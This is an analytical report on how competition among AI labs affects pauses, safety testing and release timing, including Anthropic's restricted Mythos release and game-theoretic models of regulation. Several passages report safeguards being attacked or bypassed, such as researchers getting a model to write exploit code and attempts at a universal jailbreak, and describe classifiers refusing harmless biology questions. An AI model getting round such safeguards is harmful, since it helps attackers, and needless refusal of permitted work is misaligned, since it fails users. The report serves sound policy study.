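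Outsiders know about these pauses mainly because the companies described them. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay after it had begun, so rivals couldn't have responded to its start. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how anyone could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, when a lab uses its computers to refine models it has already pretrained. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. This is a real safeguard because many people at the company would know, but it would help less if the company stretched the truth without lying.

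People disagree about how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both views could be right, because a product may come out weeks late even if the research behind it has barely slowed.

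Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Investors may have been responding to something else in the announcement, and early trading is a poor guide to the long-term financial cost. But if caution costs a company little money, a lab that cares little about safety can be cautious too, so rivals learn less about Anthropic's motives. In September, Karpf had noted that Amodei's worries were not strong enough to make him delay the company's stock market listing.

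Moving staff may be a stronger signal. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to transfer more than 100 technical employees, including several senior team leaders, from building capabilities to safety-related projects, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Unlike a delay alone, such a transfer is safety investment, and it would be awkward to undo once those people had started new projects.

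Anthropic could end the delay at any time, though it couldn't recover the weeks already lost. OpenAI's September pause ended after eleven days but led to longer-lasting changes. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a review before staff can start using a research model. But because OpenAI paused after an accident, its rivals learned more about a danger they might share than about whether it would hold back without one.

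Rivals responded to Anthropic mostly with public statements. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day he first called for pacing in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted that shifting focus to safety would have a cost (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). Hours after Amodei's announcement in November, Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). His proposal was for the industry and came with no matching delay to OpenAI's own training. OpenAI had also been discussing for weeks how to pace development, so the timing is weak evidence that it was responding to Anthropic.

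The order of events is also consistent with Anthropic having been the follower. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. A rival's pause reduces the competitive disadvantage of pausing too, as it would if caution were a strategic complement. But Amodei didn't give OpenAI's pauses as a reason, and two labs facing similar dangers might slow down at about the same time without watching each other.

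These exchanges fit a situation in which each lab would hold back if it were sure the others would too. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone and a lack of tools for slowing down together. Statements of support may help labs coordinate, but a lab that intends to race can make them just as easily.

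### A wait inside the lab

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This reduces the head start a lab gets from using a strong model privately. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress it expects, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

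The 14-day wait would thus do more than the six-week delay, because it applies to each new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

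Rivals can't see whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, since the model and the research are inside the company. An embedded evaluator could check if Anthropic let the evaluator see when training ended and what its researchers used the model for. But Anthropic has called the wait an experiment and can end it at any time, so even with an evaluator, rivals have little reason to plan on it lasting.

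## Have labs used a lead to test more?

The models in earlier sections make different predictions about when labs stop testing a frontier system. Under preemption, a lab cuts its tests short when it fears that a rival is about to release. If each lab would rather follow, labs hold back finished AI systems until another lab releases first. If a lead gives room for caution, labs test longest when they are furthest ahead.

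### Before 2025

OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages over nine months. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* (2026) describes the delay as a general precaution, taken because OpenAI didn't know what effect the model would have. There was hardly a market for such models yet, so OpenAI lost little by waiting.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. When it released Claude in March 2023, it said that it hadn't wanted to speed up AI progress and that its model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could use. Anthropic had used its lead to be cautious, but few outsiders knew, so its decision could hardly influence rivals. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's leaders had worried about a rival releasing a chatbot first,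 which is the motive for preemption.

OpenAI took longer over GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. Testers had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI was well ahead, and its rivals needed about a year after the release to catch up. The six months of testing suggests that OpenAI was under less pressure to release than its followers, although Qi cites it in 2023 as a front-runner under more pressure. The long testing period fits the corrected version of Qi's calculation, in which a lab with a technical lead can take longer. Between GPT-4's training and its release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older model, so a lab can take its time with its strongest model while rushing to release a weaker one.

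By May 2024 OpenAI's lead had narrowed. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had to fit their tests of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing looks like preemption, though it doesn't prove that Google's plans were the reason for the short tests.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). According to City AM, some evaluators had less than a week, and one called this "reckless". The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that they described fewer resources as well as less time.

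When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told the newsletter that even inside OpenAI it was hard to find out what safety promises the company had made and whether it had kept them.

OpenAI's testing time fell as its lead shrank, which is what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a front-runner whose rivals are catching up. But many later models were upgrades of earlier ones, so testers had less to discover than they did with GPT-4, and software had taken over some of their work. Automation could explain why testing took less time, but it doesn't easily explain the complaint about resources, unless OpenAI was replacing staff time with computing power. The evidence also comes from anonymous people who were unhappy with the change.

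### Four releases in twelve days

Qi says that the four frontier releases of November 2025 came within six days, but the dates in the paper cover twelve.

| Lab | Model | Release date given by Qi |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | from 12 November |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 17 November |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November |

No lab can train a frontier model in twelve days, so all four models must have been nearly finished when the first came out. A rival's release could therefore affect only the last stage of work. But if labs were testing for days rather than months, that stage could include most of the testing.

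Preemption could produce this pattern if each lab hurried to avoid being last, but waiting could produce it too. If several labs had finished models and none wanted to go first, a single release would prompt the others to release theirs, as in the late equilibrium that Fudenberg and Tirole describe. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know when each lab finished its model and how much testing it had planned, which the release dates don't show. The labs may also have reached the same point at the same time because they buy similar chips and use similar methods.

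The later labs are less likely to have been waiting to learn whether the earlier models were safe. Anthropic released last, twelve days after OpenAI. If a flaw takes an average of six months of public use to surface, as in the earlier example, Anthropic had about a 6 percent chance of seeing it in GPT-5.1 before releasing its own model.

Later events are better evidence of hurry. Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and in December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" and moved resources away from planned products to speed up the company's response. Qi also cites unnamed industry sources who said that models were held only briefly before release and that employees had asked for delays without success. OpenAI sped up just after losing the lead, and soon regained it.

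### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a leader holding back came a few months later. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's tests, early signs during training pointed to very strong abilities. The company therefore spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done such a check. The first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

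Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the members. The programme had about 50 members before Anthropic expanded it to roughly 200 in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

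According to the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Rivals could not have predicted it from Anthropic's published commitments, and the company was free to reverse it.

Partners used the time to fix software. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with the model's help, as *The Oracle's Gambit* reports. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), 21 organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Some of the increase may come from spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software that earlier AI tools had already checked. Whatever the cause of the increase, the repairs also made it safer for a rival to release a model with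 similar skills, so OpenAI benefited from Anthropic's delay without paying for it.

### What Anthropic did before the general release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had initially judged a Mythos model too dangerous to release. Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, only to Glasswing partners.

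The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The company also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

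Some of this was clearly safety investment, not just delay. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A lab with a rival close behind would have found it harder to spare those staff.

The release of Fable 5 also shows signs of hurry. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The classifiers block most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, because Anthropic had not yet found a reliable way to tell harmless questions from harmful ones. Broad blocking let it release the model sooner, but customers had harmless requests refused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier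 models, had only a brief period with the safeguards before the launch and still made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released the model despite this finding, which it disclosed.

Anthropic had also become less certain about the danger. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it concluded that the model fell short of its danger threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it again places the model below that threshold, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. As Anthropic grew less sure about the model itself, it widened access and relied more on the classifiers.

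Safety may not have been the only reason for the nine-week wait. Fable 5 cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic put it on subscription plans for only two weeks at first because the company wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity. Anthropic might therefore have struggled to offer Mythos Preview to everyone in April even if the model had been harmless. Anthropic also gave up less by waiting because it could use the model in its own work and sell it to partners.

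### How soon OpenAI caught up

Anthropic's lead was real but hard to measure at first. Using an index of about fifteen tests of hacking skill, Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were level, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

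AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares GPT-5.5 with a newer version of Mythos Preview. The institute published it on 13 May, judging by Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

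OpenAI answered with GPT-5.6, which it released to a small group on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July. The following scores for Sol, the largest model in the family, come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (general ability) | 58.9 | Fable 5: 59.9 |
| Coding Agent Index | 80 | Fable 5: 77.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 64.6% | Fable 5: 80% |
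| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | 73.5% | Mythos Preview: 74.2%; Mythos 5: 78% |

OpenAI had nearly caught up in general ability a month after Fable 5 came out. It had nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench 80 days after Anthropic gave that model to partners. Epoch AI's trend line would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until about November, but ExploitBench is only one benchmark, not the whole index, and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

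By this report's calculation, Anthropic kept Mythos-level models from the general public for 63 of those 80 days, then released Fable 5 while it was still slightly ahead. The front-runner in Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly uses its lead for safety up to the point where a rival would overtake it. But Anthropic couldn't know exactly when GPT-5.6 would be ready, so it may have got the timing right by luck, or hurried in June because it expected a rival.

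The episode also fits Qi's prediction that a lab with a big improvement will wait longer than a lab with a small one. In Qi's account, the lab waits to increase its advantage in quality, so it could delay a release without any concern for safety. The extra staff on safeguards are better evidence of caution than the delay.

### How the government cut the head start

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred Anthropic from serving foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

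The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with older and weaker models, including some from rivals, and all of them could write the same code. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often.

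In those weeks, this hurt the leader more than its own caution did. Fable 5 came out 30 days before the general release of GPT-5.6, but customers could use it for only about 11 of those days. This is an example of the pioneer's penalty that Stern found in medical devices, though here the delay came after the release. Before it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI could see from the dispute what officials objected to.

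OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI then began with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI wanted a broad release but agreed to wait, whereas Anthropic had chosen its restricted release in April. We therefore can't treat OpenAI's preview as evidence that a follower copies a careful leader. In June, Anthropic promised to give officials more access to its most capable models before release. If both labs now test for longer, government pressure may be the reason.

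### Did the leader test longer than the follower?

The spring and summer 2026 releases are the best comparison of a leader and a follower, because the models had similar abilities and came out within months of each other.

| | Anthropic, leader | OpenAI, follower |
|---|---|---|
| Time before any limited release | Six weeks from the start of wide internal use | "Multiple weeks" of attacks on its own safeguards |
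| Time from limited to general release | 63 days | 13 days |
| Reported attacks on safeguards | Over 1,000 hours by outside testers, plus internal and contracted teams | About 700,000 hours of automated attacks on A100-equivalent chips, plus human teams |

The leader took longer between limited and general release, but the two labs didn't measure the same thing, and neither published how many days its staff spent testing. Anthropic's 63 days are the gap between the releases of two different models, so they show how long the public waited for this level of ability, not how long anyone tested Fable 5. The "multiple weeks" in OpenAI's preview announcement could mean three weeks or ten.

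Qi predicts that competition shortens the period in which a lab offers a model to only a few customers, because each extra week loses more sales when a rival is already on the market. OpenAI limited access for 13 days and Anthropic for 63, which fits that prediction. It also fits the simpler explanation that Anthropic had to invent safeguards for this level of ability, while OpenAI came to the problem later, when much of the software was already safer.

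Automation makes the length of a test a poor measure of the effort put into it. By this report's calculation, a lab with 10,000 such chips could run OpenAI's 700,000 hours of attacks in about three days. A short test can therefore contain more attempts than GPT-4's testers made in six months, but it may miss dangers that automated attacks aren't designed to find. Anthropic reports that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much. A shorter evaluation might have ended before Anthropic found them.

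Anthropic began wide internal use of an early Mythos Preview after a one-day review, then waited six weeks before releasing the model to partners. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that the review was new and had received little attention. It also relays Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model. A race to do research faster would put the most pressure on these internal checks.

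### What outsiders could check

Outside evaluators can confirm part of what the labs report. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before or during the preview and reports that OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions from METR about risk. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

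Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government bodies, for tests of hacking, weapons and loss of control. AISI's first published results came from an earlier and weaker version than the one Glasswing partners received, so even an evaluator with pre-release access can publish results for a different model from the one customers get.

Caution can also make a model harder to check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but its safeguards interfered. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index to Opus 4.8. OpenAI left Fable 5 out of its published chart for one biology test because the model refused most of the questions. A follower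 may therefore learn less about the abilities of a leader's model when the leader is careful.

Independent ratings cover more labs but are less direct evidence about testing. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded eight companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. The companies closest to the frontier had the best grades, which is what we would expect if a lead let companies be more cautious. But they also had more money and staff than most of the others, and they faced more public scrutiny. Google had the lowest grade of the top three just after Gemini 3 had put it ahead. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a lab that tests thoroughly but publishes little would score badly.

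Comparing one lab's releases over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it was far ahead, and reportedly only days on its models in early 2025, when the race was close. But in June 2026, when it was behind, it reported its most extensive evaluation yet, which suggests that position alone doesn't decide how much labs test. The new model, GPT-5.6, was more dangerous because it was much better at hacking than its predecessor, and a mistake would have had worse consequences because the government was watching. Those two changes probably did more to increase OpenAI's testing than its place in the race.

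## Which rules would make a lead compatible with more testing?

A lab may test too little because it fears that a rival will release first, because it expects to learn from the rival's release, or because other people would bear most of the harm. A rule can solve one of these problems without solving the others. Qi compares several rules in the race described earlier, where the first lab to release gets 70 percent of the market. In the corrected version of that race, one lab releases at time 0.38 with a quality of 0.32, and the other waits until 2.40.

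### A minimum standard for every lab

The best rule in Qi's comparison forbids any release below a quality of 0.93. A model reaches that quality at time 2.64, the best release date for society. Neither lab can release earlier, so both release then. By this report's calculation, each earns 0.357, compared with 0.215 in the race. Both gain because each can wait without the other releasing first.

A lab with a technical lead gains even more from the standard. Suppose one lab develops at half the speed of the other. Without a rule, the faster lab earns 0.303 and the slower one 0.175. Under the standard, the faster lab is ready at 2.64 and the slower one at 5.28, and they earn 0.499 and 0.164 respectively, by this report's calculation. The standard protects a lead that comes from better development, because a slower rival can no longer get ahead by releasing a worse model. Slower labs have a reason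 to oppose the rule, since they earn less under it.

A standard that is too low can do harm. Qi concludes that any standard between the quality in the race and the social optimum improves welfare. This is true if both labs would otherwise rush, but not in the corrected version, where one lab waits. The table, calculated for this report, uses Qi's welfare measure.

| Minimum quality | What the labs do | Welfare |
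|---|---|---|
| None | One releases at 0.38, the other at 2.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | One releases at 0.60, the other at 2.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.48 | Both release at 0.65 | −0.06 |
| 0.70 | Both release at 1.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.93 | Both release at 2.64 | 0.71 |

With a minimum standard of 0.45, the second lab would rather take 30 percent of the market with a good model than split the market with a poor one. At 0.48, splitting the market becomes slightly more valuable to the second lab, so it also releases at once, and the public gets two poor models instead of one. The standard has to reach about 0.52 before it is reliably better than no rule.

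In Qi's model, quality rises with time alone. A real standard would require an AI system to pass tests, so labs would have to pay for testing. Such a rule could also benefit the labs. In Bai's example, each lab skips even free tests because it expects the other to release immediately. Both would earn nearly twice as much if neither could release an untested system.

The rule depends on good tests, which someone has to write. Qi notes that European standards bodies have repeatedly missed their deadlines for the technical standards under the EU's AI Act. Without precise requirements, the Act may delay releases without guaranteeing quality. Labs can also release first in countries where the standard doesn't apply.

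### Rules for companies that adapt a model

Many companies build products on another developer's general model. A government could set safety rules for the developer, for the companies that adapt the model, or for both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a Stackelberg game to study this choice. The developer moves first by investing in the model's performance and safety. The adapter then improves both further and sells the product, and the two share the revenue.

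The paper's main numerical example assumes an equal revenue split. Each unit of safety or performance brings in 1 unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of what it adds. The results below come from applying the paper's formulas to several possible rules.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
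| 0.40 for the adapter's product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.40 for the developer's model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| 0.50 for the model and 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

In the second row, a minimum safety of 0.40 backfires, even though it is below the 0.50 the product would have had without any rule. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.40 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety and leaves the whole cost to the adapter. In this example, the developer does this once the minimum exceeds 0.375. Laufer and colleagues prove that, given costs of this general form, a backfiring rule exists whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation.

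A minimum safety standard for the developer alone never backfires in their model. Suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and increase what each earns. Without a rule, each company invests less than would be best for the pair, because the other gets half the revenue from its efforts. Minimums for both commit them to investing more, much as a minimum standard does for Qi's labs.

The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the race between labs. If several developers were competing for the same adapters, a developer that cut its safety work might lose customers to a rival whose AI model needed less fixing.

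### Do mandatory waiting periods backfire?

Qi concludes that a mandatory waiting period makes models worse. Under this rule, a lab has to wait between announcing that its model is finished and releasing it. The lab can't improve the model during the wait, because regulators are reviewing that version. Qi argues that labs would announce earlier to keep their place in the race. With a wait of 0.19, half the time to the first release, they would announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38. Quality would fall from 0.32 to 0.17, and welfare from −0.587 to −1.144.

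Qi's own formulas don't support this. Let Δ be the length of the wait. A leader that announces at date a earns

0.7 × e^(−0.1(a + Δ)) × q(a).

The follower picks the announcement date b that gives it the most, and earns

0.3 × e^(−0.1(b + Δ)) × q(b).

The wait multiplies both amounts by e^(−0.1Δ). A lab deciding whether to lead compares the two amounts, so the factor cancels and the first announcement still comes at 0.38. Qi's appendix cancels the same factor and reaches the original condition, but then gives the announcement date as 0.38 minus the wait.

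The correction holds in the numerical example. With a wait of 0.19, a lab would earn about 0.12 by announcing at 0.19 and 0.21 by following, so neither lab would announce that early. The first lab announces at 0.38 and releases at 0.57, with the same quality of 0.32 as before. If both labs rush, as Qi assumes, welfare is −0.576, slightly better than without the rule because the harm comes later.

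Labs would announce earlier if they could keep improving their models during the wait. Only the release date would then matter to them, so they would announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38, with no loss of quality. A wait shorter than 0.38 would therefore change only the announcement date, although Qi expects this version of the rule to improve models. A longer wait would work like a minimum standard, because no lab could release before it ended.

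Part of Qi's warning still applies. A wait in which nobody works on the model takes time without improving it. A lab that finds a flaw during the review can't fix it without starting again, and Qi shows that this matters more when quality is uncertain. Labs might also announce early if part of the reward for being first came with the announcement, for instance from investors. The wait would then reduce the follower's earnings by a larger proportion than the leader's.

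Qi gives the real example of China, where generative AI services have had to pass a security assessment before launch since August 2023. Qi leaves open whether this has made Chinese models worse. The corrected calculation gives no reason to expect that it has, unless one of these complications is important.

### Early access for defenders

A waiting period can make a finished model less dangerous if other people use the time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* examines this for models that are good at finding software flaws. In its Stackelberg game, the lab chooses how long to limit a new model to defenders, who repair software, before attackers get it too.

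Each round lasts a week. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work out the flaw from a repair that a defender has shipped. Five AI "experts", all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the chances of success at each step from benchmark results.

By these estimates, if both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to prepare an attack on a single flaw, and the defender needs about 10 to ship a repair. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender ships first. Giving both sides a better model doesn't put the defender ahead. As both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and defenders' losses barely change.

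The researchers then varied the estimates at random, 150 times for each of four model upgrades. Early access for defenders was the lab's best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on the upgrade. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access window was 24 weeks with two flaws to repair and 12 weeks with one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 nine weeks after giving partners Mythos Preview.

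The choice of early access is more reliable than the number of days, which depends on an assumed cost of delay. The lab in the game counts defenders' losses as its own and weighs them against that cost. The researchers had no data on it, so they assumed that a week's delay costs one twentieth of the damage that one completely unrepaired flaw causes in a week. The higher the cost of delay, the shorter the best window.

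The game also has no rival lab, so nobody can release a similar model while the defenders are working. A window of 168 days from 7 April would have lasted until 22 September, but on 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone, and its largest model nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting known flaws. A lab that expects a rival release like this has less reason to hold back, because it would lose sales and defenders would lose their head start anyway. Safeguards on the rival's public model could preserve some of that head start, but the game omits them.

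A rule that gave defenders the same head start with every lab's models would remove this problem. If Qi's formulas are a good guide, an equal wait for all labs would not make them finish their models sooner. Defenders would still have to keep the models away from attackers, and the rule would help only against dangers that someone can fix in advance.

### Making labs pay for harm

Qi also considers a tax equal to the harm from a release, (1 − q)², times the lab's market share. The tax delays the first release from 0.38 to only 0.78. In Qi's calculation, where both labs release together, welfare rises from −0.587 to 0.109, closing 54 percent of the gap between the race and the social optimum. In the corrected version, the second lab releases at 2.54, and the tax again closes 54 percent of the gap.

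The tax makes a poor model less profitable, but the labs still race because the first to release gets 70 percent of the market. By this report's calculation, even a tax of five times the harm would move the first release only to 1.28. Qi recommends combining a tax with a minimum standard.

Choi and colleagues ask how much a lab should pay after a catastrophe. A safe model earns a lone lab 1 and brings its customers a benefit of C. An unsafe model does harm D, of which the lab pays L. If λ is the chance that the model is unsafe, a release in a single period is profitable when

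1 − λ > λL,

and good for society when

(1 − λ)(1 + C) > λD.

The two conditions are the same when L = D/(1 + C). If customers gain as much as the lab does and a catastrophe does harm of 10, the lab should pay 5. Paying the full 10 would make it too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only half of the benefit.

This formula does not end a race between two labs. The earlier examples from this model already assumed a liability of 5. At a risk of 20.5 percent, with tests that catch 90 percent of unsafe models, both labs still released immediately, although each would have earned more if both had tested. By this report's calculation, the total public benefit would also have been higher, at 1.20 instead of 1.13. The right liability aligns the labs' joint interest with the public's, but each lab can still gain by taking customers from a rival that is testing.

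Higher liability could stop the race. In this example, raising it from 5 to about 5.67 would remove every case in which both labs release although the public would prefer them to test. It would also create a small range of risks, between about 19.0 and 19.8 percent, in which both labs might test although the public would prefer an early release. But a court would have to know the first-mover advantage and the precision of the labs' tests to set the right amount. A lab also can't pay more than it owns, so liability has less effect on the largest disasters.

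Choi and colleagues describe another difficulty, citing Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026). Regulators can't observe how dangerous a developer believes its system to be, so an ordinary tax on harm doesn't produce the best outcome. Guerreiro and colleagues propose rules in two stages, first for experiments with the system and then for its public release.

### Making first place worth less

Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the first-mover advantage. Governments could support models with published weights, which give customers a cheaper alternative to the leader's product. They could also give university researchers more computing power and data. Researchers might then develop more varied methods, and different labs' models would be less likely to share the same flaws. This would give labs less reason to race and to free-ride.

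Qi is less optimistic about published weights. A leader that expects a slower rival to publish a free model soon may release early to earn what it can beforehand. The more optimistic argument applies to a market where first place has never been worth much, so labs have less to race for, while Qi's applies to a leader that already has a large advantage and expects to lose it. Published weights also can't be withdrawn if a model turns out to be dangerous.

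The number of labs creates a similar conflict. Qi finds that labs release earlier when there are more of them, so a competition authority that helps new labs enter the market could make testing worse. Qi calls this the concentration paradox. The result depends on the first lab keeping the same market share however many rivals it has, and the evidence from AI customers doesn't support that assumption.

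### Sharing failed tests

If one lab finds that a method produces dangerous models, other labs that learn of this could avoid the same mistake. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) examines whether firms should have to disclose such failures. In its model, firms consider investing in the same idea, which is either good or bad for all of them. The first to invest takes the whole market, but while a firm waits, free tests may prove that the idea is bad.

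Suppose an idea has an even chance of being good, and investing costs 90 percent of what a good idea earns, so a firm breaks even when it is 90 percent sure the idea is good. If a bad idea fails one firm's tests once per unit of time on average, a firm that sees only its own results needs 2.20 units of time without a failure to become that sure. Two firms that share every failure need only 1.10, by this report's calculation. They then invest immediately, because each fears that the other will. They are still only 90 percent sure that the idea is good, so disclosure speeds up the race without making the result safer.

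Secrecy slows the firms down, because a rival that hasn't invested may have given up without telling anyone. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2022), an earlier version of the research, concludes that a planner who mainly wants to avoid bad projects may prefer firms to keep their results private.

Disclosure also puts the more open firm at a disadvantage. A secretive firm knows that its open rival would have announced any failure it found. The open firm must worry that the secretive one is hiding a failure, so it is more reluctant to go first. A careful lab that publishes its failures could therefore lose its lead to one that doesn't. Bobtcheff and colleagues recommend making the market less winner-take-all before promoting disclosure.

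This advice is encouraging for AI labs that sell to developers, since their market isn't close to winner-take-all. In Choi and colleagues' model, sharing test results also made labs much less likely to miss a danger. But testing costs no money in either model, so neither can show whether a lab would cut its own testing budget and rely on failures its rivals publish.

### The rules in December 2026

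The EU's AI Act comes closest to a minimum standard. Qi notes that it requires adversarial testing and incident reports for the largest general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their sale since 2 August. It can also fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law covers sales in Europe, so a lab can still race to release elsewhere.

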